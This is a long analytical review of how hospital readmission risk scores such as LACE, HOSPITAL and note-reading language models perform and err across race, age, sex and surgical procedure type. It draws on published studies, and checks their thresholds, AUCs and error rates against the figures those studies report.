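The Medicare model with its published weights had a reported Brier score of 0.44 in Maryland, although its average predicted risk was only 10.5%. When predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, the average squared error can't exceed the average prediction plus the base rate. The base rate for these patients was probably about 15%, judging by the retrained model's average prediction, so the true Brier score can't have been much above 0.25.

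Even correct Brier scores wouldn't show which group had the better calibration. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a model can have a low Brier score and poor calibration. The score also depends on the base rate, so comparing groups with different base rates can mislead. A model that gave every patient in Maryland their own group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated for both White and Black patients, but its Brier score would be 0.099 for White patients and 0.111 for Black patients.

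Wang, Weiner and colleagues describe the fit of the models as excellent, but their other calibration test, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, indicates the opposite. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares the expected number of readmissions in each with the actual number. As *Validation of the chronic disease score-infectious disease (CDS-ID)* explains, a P value below .05 indicates a significant lack of fit. Sharma and colleagues read the test this way when they judged LACE's calibration acceptable in Australia, with a P value of .088. Wang, Weiner and colleagues got P values below .001 for every model and group.

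Those P values are evidence of poor fit, but they don't measure how poor it is. With hundreds of thousands of patients, the test detects differences too small to matter in patient care. So the study doesn't establish whether any of these models is equally well calibrated for Black and White patients.

### Differences between hospitals

The gaps also varied widely between hospitals within each state. With LACE and the original Medicare model, most Maryland hospitals had a higher false positive rate for Black patients and a higher false negative rate for White patients. Florida's hospitals varied more, and very large gaps were more common there. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since a small hospital may have few readmissions among Black patients in a year.

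When Wang, Weiner and colleagues grouped hospitals by their share of Black patients, the racial gaps shrank toward zero as that share rose. This was clearest in Maryland hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals above that share, the gaps for LACE and the modified HOSPITAL score reversed.

The Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black had smaller gaps in readmission rates between Black and White patients, but this didn't mean their care was better. They were in neighborhoods with few resources, and their readmission rates were above average for both groups. Similar error rates are easier to achieve when two groups have similar readmission rates, so a score can look fairest at a hospital where both groups have high rates.

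## Age: one threshold for patients of 20 and 90

The Maryland and Florida study compared errors by race and income but not by age. With LACE, the differences between age groups can be much larger than those the study found. LACE has no item for age, but it gives points for long stays and chronic diseases. In an English hospital, a threshold of 10 classified two thirds of patients aged 80 or over as high-risk, but almost no young adults.

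### How patients of different ages reach 10 points

Suppose a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old each spend five days in hospital after an emergency admission. Each has a LACE score of 7, with 4 points for the length of stay and 3 for the emergency admission. The 20-year-old has no chronic disease and would need three emergency department visits in the previous six months to reach the threshold of 10. The 90-year-old has dementia, which adds 3 points, and reaches 10 without any earlier visit. If the older patient had heart failure and COPD instead of dementia, the score would be 12, because LACE assigns 5 points to a comorbidity index of 4.

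A patient with no chronic disease and no recent emergency visits can reach a score of 10 only by staying at least 14 days after an emergency admission. The comorbidity list also suits older patients better. For example, it omits sickle cell disease and epilepsy, which can bring a young adult back to hospital repeatedly.

This doesn't prove that the threshold is unfair to young people, who may score low because they are less likely to be readmitted. To find out, researchers have to compare scores with readmissions within each age group.

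### Five age bands in an English hospital

Two papers compare LACE scores across ages using the same 32,270 patients, who were discharged alive from one English hospital between April 2017 and March 2019. The data exclude cancer and obstetric cases. Heppleston and colleagues reported LACE scores by age. Fry, Heppleston and colleagues (2020) then calculated a threshold for each age band in *Derivation of age-adjusted LACE index thresholds in the prediction of mortality*.

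The thresholds in the table are for frequent readmission, which means two or more unplanned returns within 28 days. Of the patients, 3.3% had a frequent readmission, while 11.6% returned at least once.

| Age | Patients | Scored 10 or more | Frequent readmission | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 8,403 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 5.1 |
| 50–59 | 4,304 | 5.6% | 1.5% | 7.5 |
| 60–69 | 4,739 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 9.1 |
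| 70–79 | 6,068 | 39.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 |
| 80 and over | 8,756 | 66.6% | 6.7% | 12.0 |

Frequent readmission was six to seven times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but the oldest patients were 39 times as likely to score 10 or more. Adults under 50 made up 26% of the patients but only 1.5% of those labelled high-risk.

Fry and colleagues define the best threshold as the point where sensitivity equals specificity. It rises from 5.1 in the youngest group to 12.0 in the oldest for predicting frequent readmission, and from 5.0 to 11.6 for predicting death within six months.

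### What a lower threshold would cost

In the youngest group, 87 patients had frequent readmissions. A threshold of 10 found 15 of them, and a threshold of 5 found 75.

The lower threshold also produces many more false positives. Fry and colleagues report the false positive rate in this group only for predicting death, where it rises from 1.6% to 33.2%. But a threshold labels the same patients high-risk whichever outcome it is used to predict, so the figures for frequent readmission can be calculated from the published ones.

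| Patients aged 18–49 | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | about 142 | about 2,810 |
| Frequent readmissions found | 15 | 75 |
| False positives | about 127 | about 2,735 |
| PPV | 11% | 3% |

The hospital would have to label about 2,670 more young patients high-risk to find 60 more with frequent readmissions, or roughly 44 labeled for each one found. That ratio might be acceptable for an automated text message, but probably not for a series of nurse visits.

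Scores are whole numbers, so a threshold of 5.1 must be rounded to 5 or 6 in practice. The sensitivity and specificity implied by the paper's likelihood ratios appear to correspond to a threshold of 6, which would find about 58 of the 87 patients, with about 1,700 false positives. This threshold is less extreme but still labels about a fifth of the young patients high-risk.

The method for choosing the best threshold does not account for how rare the outcome is. In this group, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to less than one patient, while one point of specificity corresponds to 83 patients. Balancing the two rates therefore allows a very large number of false positives. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital should also consider the benefits, risks and costs of the care that follows the label.

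For patients aged 80 or over, the method suggests a higher threshold. Raising it from 10 to 12 would reduce the number labelled high-risk from about 5,830 to just under 4,000, based on the published likelihood ratios. The score would then identify 867 of the patients who died within six months, down from 1,127. A hospital that used the freed staff time for younger patients would move help away from a group with much higher mortality.

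Fry and colleagues nonetheless recommend directing programs at younger people, who they say have "the greatest probability of future readmissions". But in their data, 14.4% of the oldest group had two or more readmissions over two years, compared with 3.3% of the youngest. People aged 80 or over were 27% of the patients but had about 56% of the frequent readmissions within 28 days.

Nearly 20% of the patients over 70 with frequent readmissions died within six months, compared with less than 5% of those under 60, so a younger patient who keeps returning may have many more years of hospital stays ahead. But LACE predicts outcomes over the next 30 days, and these studies don't show that it can identify such patients years in advance.

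### Weaker ranking among older patients

Changing the threshold can't help much if a score ranks patients poorly. At the English hospital, LACE had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for frequent readmission in every age band up to 79, and 0.76 for patients aged 80 and over. For death within six months, the AUC fell from 0.80 in the youngest group to 0.64 in the oldest.

These AUCs for readmission are unusually high for LACE, perhaps partly because patients who return twice within a month differ more from the rest than patients who return once. The data may also be flawed. If a patient with several stays was scored at one of the later ones, the score would include emergency visits from the readmissions themselves.

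Studies of a single readmission in older patients give much lower AUCs. *Performance of the LACE index to identify elderly patients at high risk* (Low, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested LACE on 17,006 patients aged 65 or over who went home from Singapore General Hospital, using each patient's first stay in 2014. Within 30 days, 2,051 (12.1%) were readmitted. The AUC was 0.595.

Low and colleagues compare this with the AUC of 0.70 from *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, which covered adults of all ages in Singapore. That figure came from a regression with several other variables, so LACE alone probably scored lower. Low and colleagues also tried a larger model that added age, sex, race, earlier hospital use, number of drugs, public rental housing and other variables to LACE. Its AUC of 0.628 is fairer to compare with 0.70, and it still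 suggests that older patients are harder to rank.

In the Singapore study, a LACE threshold of 10 identified only 6.9% of the readmitted patients. A threshold of 6 identified 54.3%, but it also labelled as high-risk 5,916 patients who were not readmitted. Both figures probably count only scores above the threshold, because the median score was 6, so at least half of the patients scored 6 or more, yet only 41% were labelled high-risk at the threshold of 6.

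Sun, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment*, studied 1,509 patients with a median age of 82 on an acute geriatric ward in Taichung, Taiwan. Within 30 days, 15.4% had an unplanned return to the same hospital. LACE and HOSPITAL both had an AUC of 0.59. The HOSPITAL score was at a disadvantage because two of its seven items were the same for everyone, since all patients counted as having had a procedure and none were discharged from an oncology service.

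The ranking did not get worse at the highest ages. For patients aged 85 or over, the AUC was 0.61 for LACE and 0.62 for HOSPITAL, compared with 0.58 for both in patients under 85. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues suggest a LACE threshold of 16 for this ward and report a sensitivity of 8.6%. That figure appears to be a mistake, because the sensitivities in their table add up to 100% across all scores. Each must therefore be the share of readmitted patients with exactly that score, rather than that score or higher. If we add the shares from 10 upward, the usual threshold of 10 would identify 81% of the readmitted patients, but it would also label 69% of the others high-risk. About 71% of the ward would be high-risk, and 18% of those patients would be readmitted. The rate among all patients on the ward is 15%, so a nurse would learn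 very little from the label.

In Singapore, only about 4% of the patients scored above 10. The median stay there was 3 days, compared with 10 days in Taichung. A threshold of 10 can therefore label most older patients high-risk in one hospital and very few in another, even though LACE ranks patients about equally badly in both.

### Note-reading models

Models that read clinical notes have also ranked older patients less accurately, even though they might pick up details about these patients that a points table misses. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started from NYUTron's pretrained weights and trained a language model, ClinicLLM, to predict readmission from doctors' admission notes, using data from four hospitals. Its overall AUC was 0.736 on new patients from July to December 2021.

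| Group | AUC | Calibration error | Readmitted | Training notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.752 | 0.21 | 4.5% | 24,147 |
| 18–35 | 0.808 | 0.26 | 8.5% | 16,707 |
| 35–60 | 0.747 | 0.21 | 11.3% | 40,937 |
| Above 60 | 0.648 | 0.22 | 20.0% | 79,858 |
| Low comorbidity | 0.748 | 0.25 | 9.4% | 110,258 |
| Moderate comorbidity | 0.669 | 0.22 | 20.3% | 21,830 |
| High comorbidity | 0.614 | 0.20 | 27.1% | 25,160 |
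| Severe comorbidity | 0.581 | 0.19 | 33.0% | 4,525 |
| Private insurance | 0.764 | 0.22 | 11.2% | 105,328 |
| Government insurance | 0.652 | 0.22 | 20.3% | 54,705 |
| Self-pay | 0.778 | 0.38 | 6.3% | 1,257 |
| Other insurance | 0.640 | 0.35 | 16.8% | 483 |

The AUC was 0.16 lower for patients above 60 than for those aged 18 to 35. A shortage of examples can't explain this, since patients above 60 supplied about half of the training notes and young adults only a tenth. The low AUCs for older patients, those with comorbidities and those with government insurance may largely reflect the same people, since many patients above 60 have several chronic diseases and government insurance includes Medicare. Rahman and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

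The overall AUC overstates how well the model ranks patients above 60, the age group it ranked worst. If the readmission rates in the table also hold for the training notes, this group accounted for about two thirds of readmissions. The overall figure is higher partly because ranking older patients above younger ones raises it, but that doesn't help a nurse choose between two 80-year-olds.

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and the observed readmission rate, so 0.22 means 22 percentage points. The error was similar across age groups, but too large in all of them for a doctor to quote the predicted risk to a patient. Only 4.5% of patients under 18 were readmitted, so their average gap of 21 points must come mostly from overestimates.

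According to Rahman and colleagues, NYUTron also did worse for patients over 80. Jiang and colleagues, who built NYUTron, left the causes of such differences between patient groups to future work.

A smaller recent study suggests that information from notes may help older patients less. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a model that adds information from text to ordinary record data. It identified 11.4 percentage points more of the readmissions among middle-aged patients than a model without the text, but only 5.1 points more among elderly patients. Its overall AUC was slightly lower (0.638 compared with 0.648), so at least part of the gain in sensitivity may come from labelling more patients high-risk.

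### A Boston database with conflicting results

In a 2026 study, Adisa called the model equitable and found almost no difference in its performance by age. Adisa used MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, to compare 16 subgroups by race, age, sex and insurance. All 16 were within Adisa's limits, which allow gaps of up to 0.05 in AUC and 10 percentage points in false negative rate.

| Age | Admissions | AUC | FNR | PPV |
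|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–50 | 16,056 | 0.685 | 38.9% | 28.5% |
| 51–65 | 17,540 | 0.690 | 38.7% | 28.7% |
| 66–75 | 12,687 | 0.693 | 39.1% | 28.0% |
| 76–85 | 9,934 | 0.686 | 39.1% | 28.3% |
| Over 85 | 6,068 | 0.697 | 37.6% | 30.0% |

The limits are generous. An AUC gap of 0.05 is about as large as NYUTron's advantage over the model with four LACE variables. An FNR gap of 10 points would mean missing 100 more of every 1,000 patients who return in one group than in another. But the gaps by age were only 0.012 in AUC and about 1.5 points in FNR, so stricter limits would have led to the same conclusion.

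The youngest age band is a bigger problem, because it groups 20-year-olds with 50-year-olds. If the model missed most readmissions among patients in their twenties, good results for those in their forties could hide it. The English studies have the same weakness, although their broad band still shows a large gap.

As with race, Adisa doesn't report base rates or false positive rates by age, and doesn't report calibration by age either. If 12% of the youngest patients and 22% of the oldest were readmitted, for instance, the reported figures would imply false positive rates of roughly 21% and 41%.

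*Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* uses the same database but reports the opposite result for ranking. Its model's AUC falls from 0.79 in the youngest age band to 0.67 in patients aged 85 or over. The model also identifies a smaller share of the readmissions in that oldest band than in any other.

The two models did about equally well for the oldest patients, with AUCs of 0.697 and 0.67, and differed mainly for the youngest. Adisa's model had 26 variables and no laboratory results, while the other had more than 23,000, including laboratory results and drugs. The extra detail may have helped the larger model rank younger patients but not the oldest. If so, Adisa's model performed similarly across age groups partly because it ranked patients in all of them only moderately well. This explanation is uncertain because the studies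 also used different test patients and definitions of readmission.

### Why older patients are harder to rank

Older patients may resemble one another more than younger patients do, which would lower the AUC of even a good model. ClinicLLM's AUC fell steadily as comorbidity rose, which fits this explanation. By Austin and Steyerberg's formula, a well-calibrated score's AUC would drop from 0.81 among young adults to 0.65 among people above 60 if risk, measured in log-odds, varied less than half as much in the older group. Nobody has measured whether risk varies that much less among older patients.

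A similar pattern appears in predictions of other outcomes. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 across age bands, while its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and the share of cases with the predicted outcome rose from 27% to 60%. According to the paper, the fall in AUC is consistent with differences in the mix of patients but does not prove that those differences caused it.

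However, LACE scores on the Taichung ward were about as spread out as those of a million Ontario patients with a mean age of 59, though much higher on average. The standard deviation in Taichung was about 3.0 points, calculated from the published distribution for patients who did not return. Van Walraven and colleagues found 3.1 in Ontario.

One more LACE point raised the odds of unplanned readmission by 18% in the original Ontario cohort but by 12% in Taichung. In a very old patient, a long stay may reflect slow recovery or a wait for care at home as well as severe illness, so the score may measure the wrong things. The patients' true risks may instead have been similar despite their different scores. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

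#### Deaths

Fry and colleagues suggest that deaths after discharge may be another reason LACE predicted readmission less well in the oldest group. A patient who dies can't be readmitted, and 6.0% of the oldest group at the English hospital died within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of the youngest.

A rough calculation suggests that deaths within 30 days explain only a small part of the difference in AUC between patients aged 80 or over (0.76) and patients in their seventies (0.84). Suppose none of the patients aged 80 or over who died within 30 days had a frequent readmission, and their LACE scores were as high as those of the patients who did have one. Leaving out the deaths would then raise the AUC from 0.76 to about 0.78. Even if every patient who died had scored higher than every patient with a frequent readmission, it would rise to only about 0.81.

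LACE also became worse at predicting death as patients got older. Patients dying before they could be readmitted can't explain this decline, so something else must weaken the score in old age.

#### Frailty and social support

The scores also lack information that matters for older patients. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* warns that LACE may underestimate their risk because it leaves out cognition, nutrition, depression and social support. Low and colleagues suggest that adding frailty, physical function and social support might improve predictions, but their hospital's administrative data didn't include these factors.

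When van Walraven and colleagues built LACE, they tested one measure of function: whether a patient needed help with daily activities such as washing or dressing. Of the patients who died or were readmitted, 11.2% needed such help, compared with 6.3% of the rest, but the final model did not include this measure. Only 323 of the 4,812 patients needed help, and the study excluded nursing home residents and people with impaired cognition. With so few frail patients, it had little chance of showing how to rank them by risk.

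Sun and colleagues had much better data, because staff assessed patients' memory, mood, nutrition, walking and ability to manage daily tasks. Readmitted patients were less independent and less well nourished on average, but neither difference clearly predicted readmission after adjustment for the HOSPITAL score and other factors. In the same adjusted analysis, a moderate walking problem was associated with about 50% higher odds of readmission. With LACE in place of HOSPITAL, the estimate for walking was similar but no longer statistically significant.

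Sun and colleagues also cite a study of an index that combines several such assessments. The index had an AUC of 0.76 for death within 90 days but only 0.59 for readmission within 30 days, the same AUC that LACE and HOSPITAL had on the Taichung ward. Frailty data may therefore be more useful for predicting which older patients will die than which will be readmitted.

The Taichung study doesn't rule out a benefit from better data. It left out 597 of 2,106 patients, including some who couldn't complete the assessment and may have been the frailest. Staff also used the assessments to plan care, which could have prevented some of the readmissions that poor function would otherwise have predicted. The researchers recorded whether patients lived alone, but not how much help their families gave.

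### Which age group is disadvantaged

In the English data, the answer depends on the measure. Of the 1,056 patients with frequent readmissions, about 872 scored 10 or more, so LACE missed about 184. Of those, 72 were under 50, so LACE missed at most 112 of the roughly 587 patients aged 80 or over who had frequent readmissions. These counts are enough to estimate the error rates for a threshold of 10.

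| LACE threshold of 10, frequent readmission | Age 18–49 | Age 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 83% | At most 19% |
| FPR | 1.5% | 64–66% |
| PPV | 11% | 8–10% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is at least four times as high for younger adults as for the oldest patients, so younger adults who will return repeatedly are more likely to go home labelled low-risk. Few younger adults return repeatedly, however, so the hospital may miss as many very old patients.

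The false positive rate is far higher for the oldest patients. An unnecessary phone call does them little harm, but a list that includes two thirds of the people over 80 may leave nurses too little time for those who need the most help.

The PPVs are close, given that the figure for younger adults rests on only 15 patients with frequent readmissions. A high-risk label meant a similar chance of frequent readmission at both ages, so by this measure LACE doesn't clearly favor either group. The gap in FNR arises largely because far fewer young patients have high scores. Lowering the threshold for young patients would find more of those who return, but the label would then mean a much lower risk for a young patient than for an old one.

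LACE, ClinicLLM and one of the two Boston models have their lowest AUCs for older patients, which means they are least able to distinguish the older patients who will be readmitted from those who won't. Older patients are also the most likely to be readmitted. Separate thresholds by age can't fix this, because they change how many older patients get help but not the order in which the score ranks them.

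## Sex: small measured differences and thin evidence

Most studies find that readmission models rank patients by risk about as well among women as among men, with AUCs that differ by 0.04 or less. False negative rates can differ much more. In the largest study to compare them, a model missed about 44% of readmissions among women and 30% among men. The only two direct tests of LACE and HOSPITAL by sex are small, and both come from the same medical service in Illinois.

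### LACE and HOSPITAL in Illinois

Robinson (2020), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index for predicting the risk of hospital*, compared the two scores on 1,781 discharges of adult medical patients from one hospital in 2015 and 2016. Patients returned to the same hospital within 30 days of 456 discharges (26%).

| | LACE, women | LACE, men | HOSPITAL, women | HOSPITAL, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
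| AUC | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| FNR | 33% | 30% | 84% | 79% |
| FPR | 54% | 54% | 4% | 5% |
| PPV | 30% | 31% | 59% | 57% |

Robinson concludes that the scores perform equivalently in women and men. This is weak evidence, because neither score ranked patients much better than chance. LACE had a PPV of about 30%, compared with 26% for choosing patients at random. Similar results for both sexes here don't show that the scores would perform equally in women and men where they predict better.

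The study was also too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The AUC gap for LACE was 0.013 (P = .613), which implies a standard error of about 0.026 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.04 in women's favor to 0.06 in men's. For HOSPITAL, the false negative rate was 5 percentage points higher in women. The published rates imply that only about 215 women and 240 men were readmitted, so this gap could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as 12 points.

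Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested fairness audits on synthetic data and warn that an audit can find no disparity either because none exists or because a group was too small to reveal one. For false negative rates, the ability to detect a disparity depends on how many patients in the smaller group had the outcome, rather than the total number of patients in the study.

Robinson counted only returns to the same hospital. If women and men differ in how often they are readmitted elsewhere, the readmission label is wrong more often for one sex. These data can't show whether they differ.

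Other figures from this hospital are hard to reconcile. In *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*, an earlier study of the same service, HOSPITAL had an AUC of 0.75 and only 8% of patients returned, compared with 26% in the later study. The gap suggests that the two studies selected patients or counted returns differently. Robinson also gives the area between the women's and men's curves for HOSPITAL as 0.008. That area can't be smaller than the difference between the areas under the two curves (the AUCs), which is at least 0.01 even after allowing for rounding, so one of the figures must be wrong.

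The other direct test, *An assessment of race and gender-based biases among readmission predicting tools* (Regmi, Parajuli and colleagues, 2021), covers heart failure patients discharged by the same service from 2016 to 2018. It found no significant gender difference for LACE or HOSPITAL. RAHF, a scale designed for heart failure, had an AUC of 0.567 in women and 0.527 in men, with a P value of .04. The researchers compared three scores by gender and race, so one P value this low among six could easily arise by chance. The gap by race was larger, with an AUC for HOSPITAL of 0.714 in the majority group and 0.633 in the minority group.

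### Separate models for women and men

*Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, a 2025 Dutch study by Markus, used records from general practices instead of hospitals. Markus trained models on 44,938 patients to predict 30-day readmission from age, sex, common illnesses and drugs. In that group, 12.2% of men and 9.8% of women returned to hospital within 30 days. Markus also trained separate models for each sex and compared the AUCs.

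| Patients and method | One model for everyone | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, LASSO | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Men, LASSO | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Women, XGBoost | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| Men, XGBoost | 0.623 | 0.627 |

Using separate models for men and women didn't help. The AUCs rose in two cases and fell in two, never by more than 0.005. Each separate model was trained on only half as many patients, which may have cancelled any benefit from fitting one sex more closely. The separate models also tended to widen the gaps in error rates, though mainly in a second task, predicting dementia.

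With one model for everyone, women had a lower false positive rate than men but a higher false negative rate. As with race and age, different base rates alone could produce this pattern.

Markus concludes that similar AUCs and calibration can hide differences in errors. This is true of AUCs, but the study measured calibration with the Brier score, which depends on the base rate. The score was 0.086 for women and 0.105 for men under LASSO, close to the 0.088 and 0.107 that would result from assigning each patient the average risk for their sex.

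*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports much better results from separate models for women and men, although the models did not predict readmission. Across five splits of the data, the average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for women and from 0.72 to 0.82 for men. But the accuracies for the women's model are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that each test set had only about 31 women.

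### A larger gap among American veterans

The surgical study at veterans' hospitals, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, is far larger, with 1.7 million cases, but 91% of them involved men. The researchers trained a readmission model on part of the data from 2013 and tested it on another part. They used the same threshold for everyone, a predicted risk of 8.8%.

| Measure | Women minus men | 95% confidence interval |
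|---|---|---|
| AUC | −0.019 | −0.063 to 0.017 |
| Sensitivity | −13.8 points | −22.2 to −7.3 |
| Specificity | +11.4 points | 9.7 to 13.1 |
| PPV | −2.5 points | −5.4 to 0.2 |
| Ratio of observed to expected readmissions | −0.077 | −0.204 to 0.051 |

The gap in sensitivity is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The test set had about 2,600 cases involving women, and the published rates imply that fewer than 200 led to a readmission.

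The model missed a much larger share of readmitted women than of readmitted men, but nothing in the study suggests that it underestimated women's risk. If anything, women labelled high-risk were slightly less likely to be readmitted than men with the same label. The rates imply that about 7% of women and 9.5% of men were readmitted, so the model would probably miss a larger share of the women even if every predicted risk were correct.

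The gap in specificity between the sexes grew from 2014 to 2023 when the researchers left the model unchanged. It stayed close to its original size in a version they recalibrated six times on the whole population. A hospital that checks a model for sex differences only once could miss this kind of change.

At the Boston hospital, Adisa found almost no difference by sex. The FNR was 38.5% for women and 39.1% for men, and the AUCs were 0.689 and 0.690. As with race and age, Adisa doesn't report the FPRs or base rates.

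An older audit, Raza's *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (2023), tested a neural network on intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. It found an FNR of 12% for women and 7% for men, and an FPR of 22% for women and 32% for men. The direction matches the veterans' study, but the figures are unreliable. Raza writes that women had the higher FPR, but the paper's table shows that men did. The model's overall recall of 0.81 implies an overall FNR of 19%, which is impossible if neither sex had an FNR above 12% on the same patients at the same threshold.

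### Emergency admissions in Scotland

Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency admission within a year, not readmission after a particular hospital stay. General practitioners use it to find patients who may need extra care. Its inputs include age and sex, and Public Health Scotland calculates it for about 80% of the population.

*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) tested SPARRA on about 4.3 million people, counting deaths as well as emergency admissions. The score was well calibrated in essentially all groups, and women and men had very similar distributions of scores. Among people labelled high-risk, a similar share of women and men had neither outcome, but among those labelled low-risk, the share who were admitted or died differed by sex.

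Thoma and colleagues call these shares false positive and false negative rates, but calculate them by dividing by the number of people with each predicted label. Their false positive rate is therefore 100% minus the PPV and isn't comparable with the FPRs above.

The researchers attribute much of the variation in SPARRA's accuracy between groups to age and sex, but their results only partly support this. Adjusting for age, sex and deprivation narrowed the gap between urban and rural people labelled low-risk but left the differences in false positives almost unchanged.

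QAdmissions, an English score for the risk of unplanned admission within a year, also ranks patients about equally well in both sexes. *Development and validation of QMortality risk prediction algorithm* reports that among people aged 65 to 100, its C-statistic was 0.757 for women and 0.751 for men. The difference is probably real, since the data include more than 160,000 admissions, but it is too small to matter in clinical practice.

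### How differences can arise without a sex variable

Leaving sex out of a model doesn't guarantee equal error rates for women and men. The models in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* missed more heart disease in women, whether or not sex was among the variables. They also had a significantly higher false positive rate for men in 13 of 16 experiments. The study concerns diagnosis, but readmission models could behave the same way, because variables other than sex also differ between women and men.

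#### Childbirth and planned returns

*Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness*, by Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha, used 1.95 million adult hospital stays in New York State in 2016 and found an AUC of 0.71 for women and 0.67 for men. The paper lists no exclusion for childbirth stays, which could make a model look better at ranking women by readmission risk.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 women in hospital have given birth, and 2% of them are readmitted. Of the other 800, 15% are readmitted, and a model ranks these 800 with an AUC of 0.67. If the model scores every childbirth stay lower than every other stay, the AUC for all 1,000 women is about 0.72, even if it ranks the childbirth stays among themselves no better than chance.

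Studies differ widely in how many childbirth stays they include. The English LACE data excluded obstetric cases, and *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (2026) included only 37 stays for pregnancy or childbirth among 66,885. None of these studies compared the same model with and without childbirth stays, so this explanation for the New York gap remains untested.

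Planned returns could have a similar effect. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* reports a single-hospital model with an AUC of 0.827 for female patients and 0.807 for male patients. But 74% of the stays labelled as planned led to a return within 30 days, which made them easy to predict. When the researchers removed the planned stays and refitted the model, its overall AUC fell to 0.726. The 0.02 gap between the sexes may therefore partly reflect which patients had planned stays.

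#### Different diagnoses and procedures

There is better evidence that the mix of illnesses among women and men affects the errors. In *Heterogeneous readmission prediction*, the rate of unplanned readmission or death ranged from 8% for muscle, bone and joint conditions to 39% for a group of blood and other cancers. If the mix of conditions differs between women and men, their base rates and error rates will usually differ too.

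Thoma and colleagues show this more directly in their Scottish study of people whom SPARRA gave a risk below 10% but who were then admitted or died. External causes, such as accidents, assaults and self-harm, were over-represented in this group compared with all admissions, much more so among men than women, and health records contain little that would predict an accident.

Even among heart failure patients, it isn't clear which sex is readmitted more often. The scoping review *Readmission rates following heart failure* found more papers with significantly higher readmission rates in men, particularly with longer follow-up. In *The Female Sex Confers Different Prognosis in Heart Failure*, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to be readmitted after adjustment. A model could therefore miss more women in one hospital and more men in another. The scoping review also advises against combining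 death and readmission into one outcome, as LACE does, because this can hide differences between the sexes.

#### Support at home

Living alone or caring for someone else could also affect women and men differently. A patient who goes home to look after a disabled spouse may have little time to recover, but neither LACE nor HOSPITAL has an item for caregiving.

The nearest evidence is in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted readmission for heart failure or death within six months, and used software to extract living conditions, marital status, financial problems and other personal circumstances from clinical notes. Adding these to a logistic regression changed the AUC from 0.586 to 0.581 in one type of heart failure and from 0.637 to 0.649 in the other. These AUCs are for women and men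 together, so they don't show whether support at home explains any difference between the sexes. The researchers also compared false negative rates by sex, but the notable gaps they describe were by race and ethnicity.

#### What doctors record

Doctors may also document some illnesses less completely in one sex. For example, a woman with unrecognized heart failure would get too low a LACE score. None of the readmission studies above tested for this. Researchers could do so by comparing records with patients' own accounts of their illnesses, as Zink and colleagues did for people with poor access to care.

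## Procedure type: surgical and medical patients under one score

Women and men, and younger and older patients, tend to have different operations, so a score that works badly for one kind of surgery makes most of its errors on the groups that usually have that surgery. Procedure type is not itself a demographic trait, however, and hospitals have good reasons to treat knee replacement patients differently from those with heart failure.

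### Different operations, different risks

Readmission rates vary more between kinds of surgery than between broad age groups. In *Risk Factors for Hospital Readmission Following Noncardiac Surgery*, McGillion, Borges and colleagues (2024) followed 36,657 patients aged 45 or over at 28 hospitals in 14 countries. Within 30 days of discharge, 7.5% were readmitted. The rate was 5.3% after orthopedic surgery and 9.8% after general (mostly abdominal) surgery, compared with 6.8% for patients under 70 and 9.1% for those aged 70 or over. After adjustment for other risk factors, the rate was 86% higher after general surgery than after orthopedic surgery, and 18% higher for patients aged 70 or over than for younger patients.

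Narrower groups of operations differ even more. *Readmission prediction after colorectal cancer surgery*, by D'Souza, Eglinton and Frizelle (2023), reports an unplanned readmission rate of 15.1% among 701 patients in Christchurch, New Zealand. Patients with a new stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) had about 2.5 times the odds of readmission of those without one, and patients with rectal cancer had roughly twice the odds of those with colon cancer.

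A patient with heart failure often returns because the disease has flared up, while a surgical patient may return because of the operation itself. In *Prior year hospital admission predicts 30-day hospital readmission after spine surgery*, Lin, Ramanathan and colleagues (2025) classified 21 of 44 unplanned readmissions in Pittsburgh as surgical, including seven for new back pain or weakness and six for an infected or reopened wound. The other 23 were medical. Five of those patients had become too weak to manage, and others had heart problems, bleeding or infections away from the wound. A score built around chronic disease might predict some of the medical returns, but it includes little information about the wound.

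### One point for any procedure

The HOSPITAL score adds one point for any procedure, whether a minor operation or the removal of part of the bowel. Nearly every patient on a surgical ward gets the point, so it hardly changes their ranking and mostly moves them all closer to the threshold.

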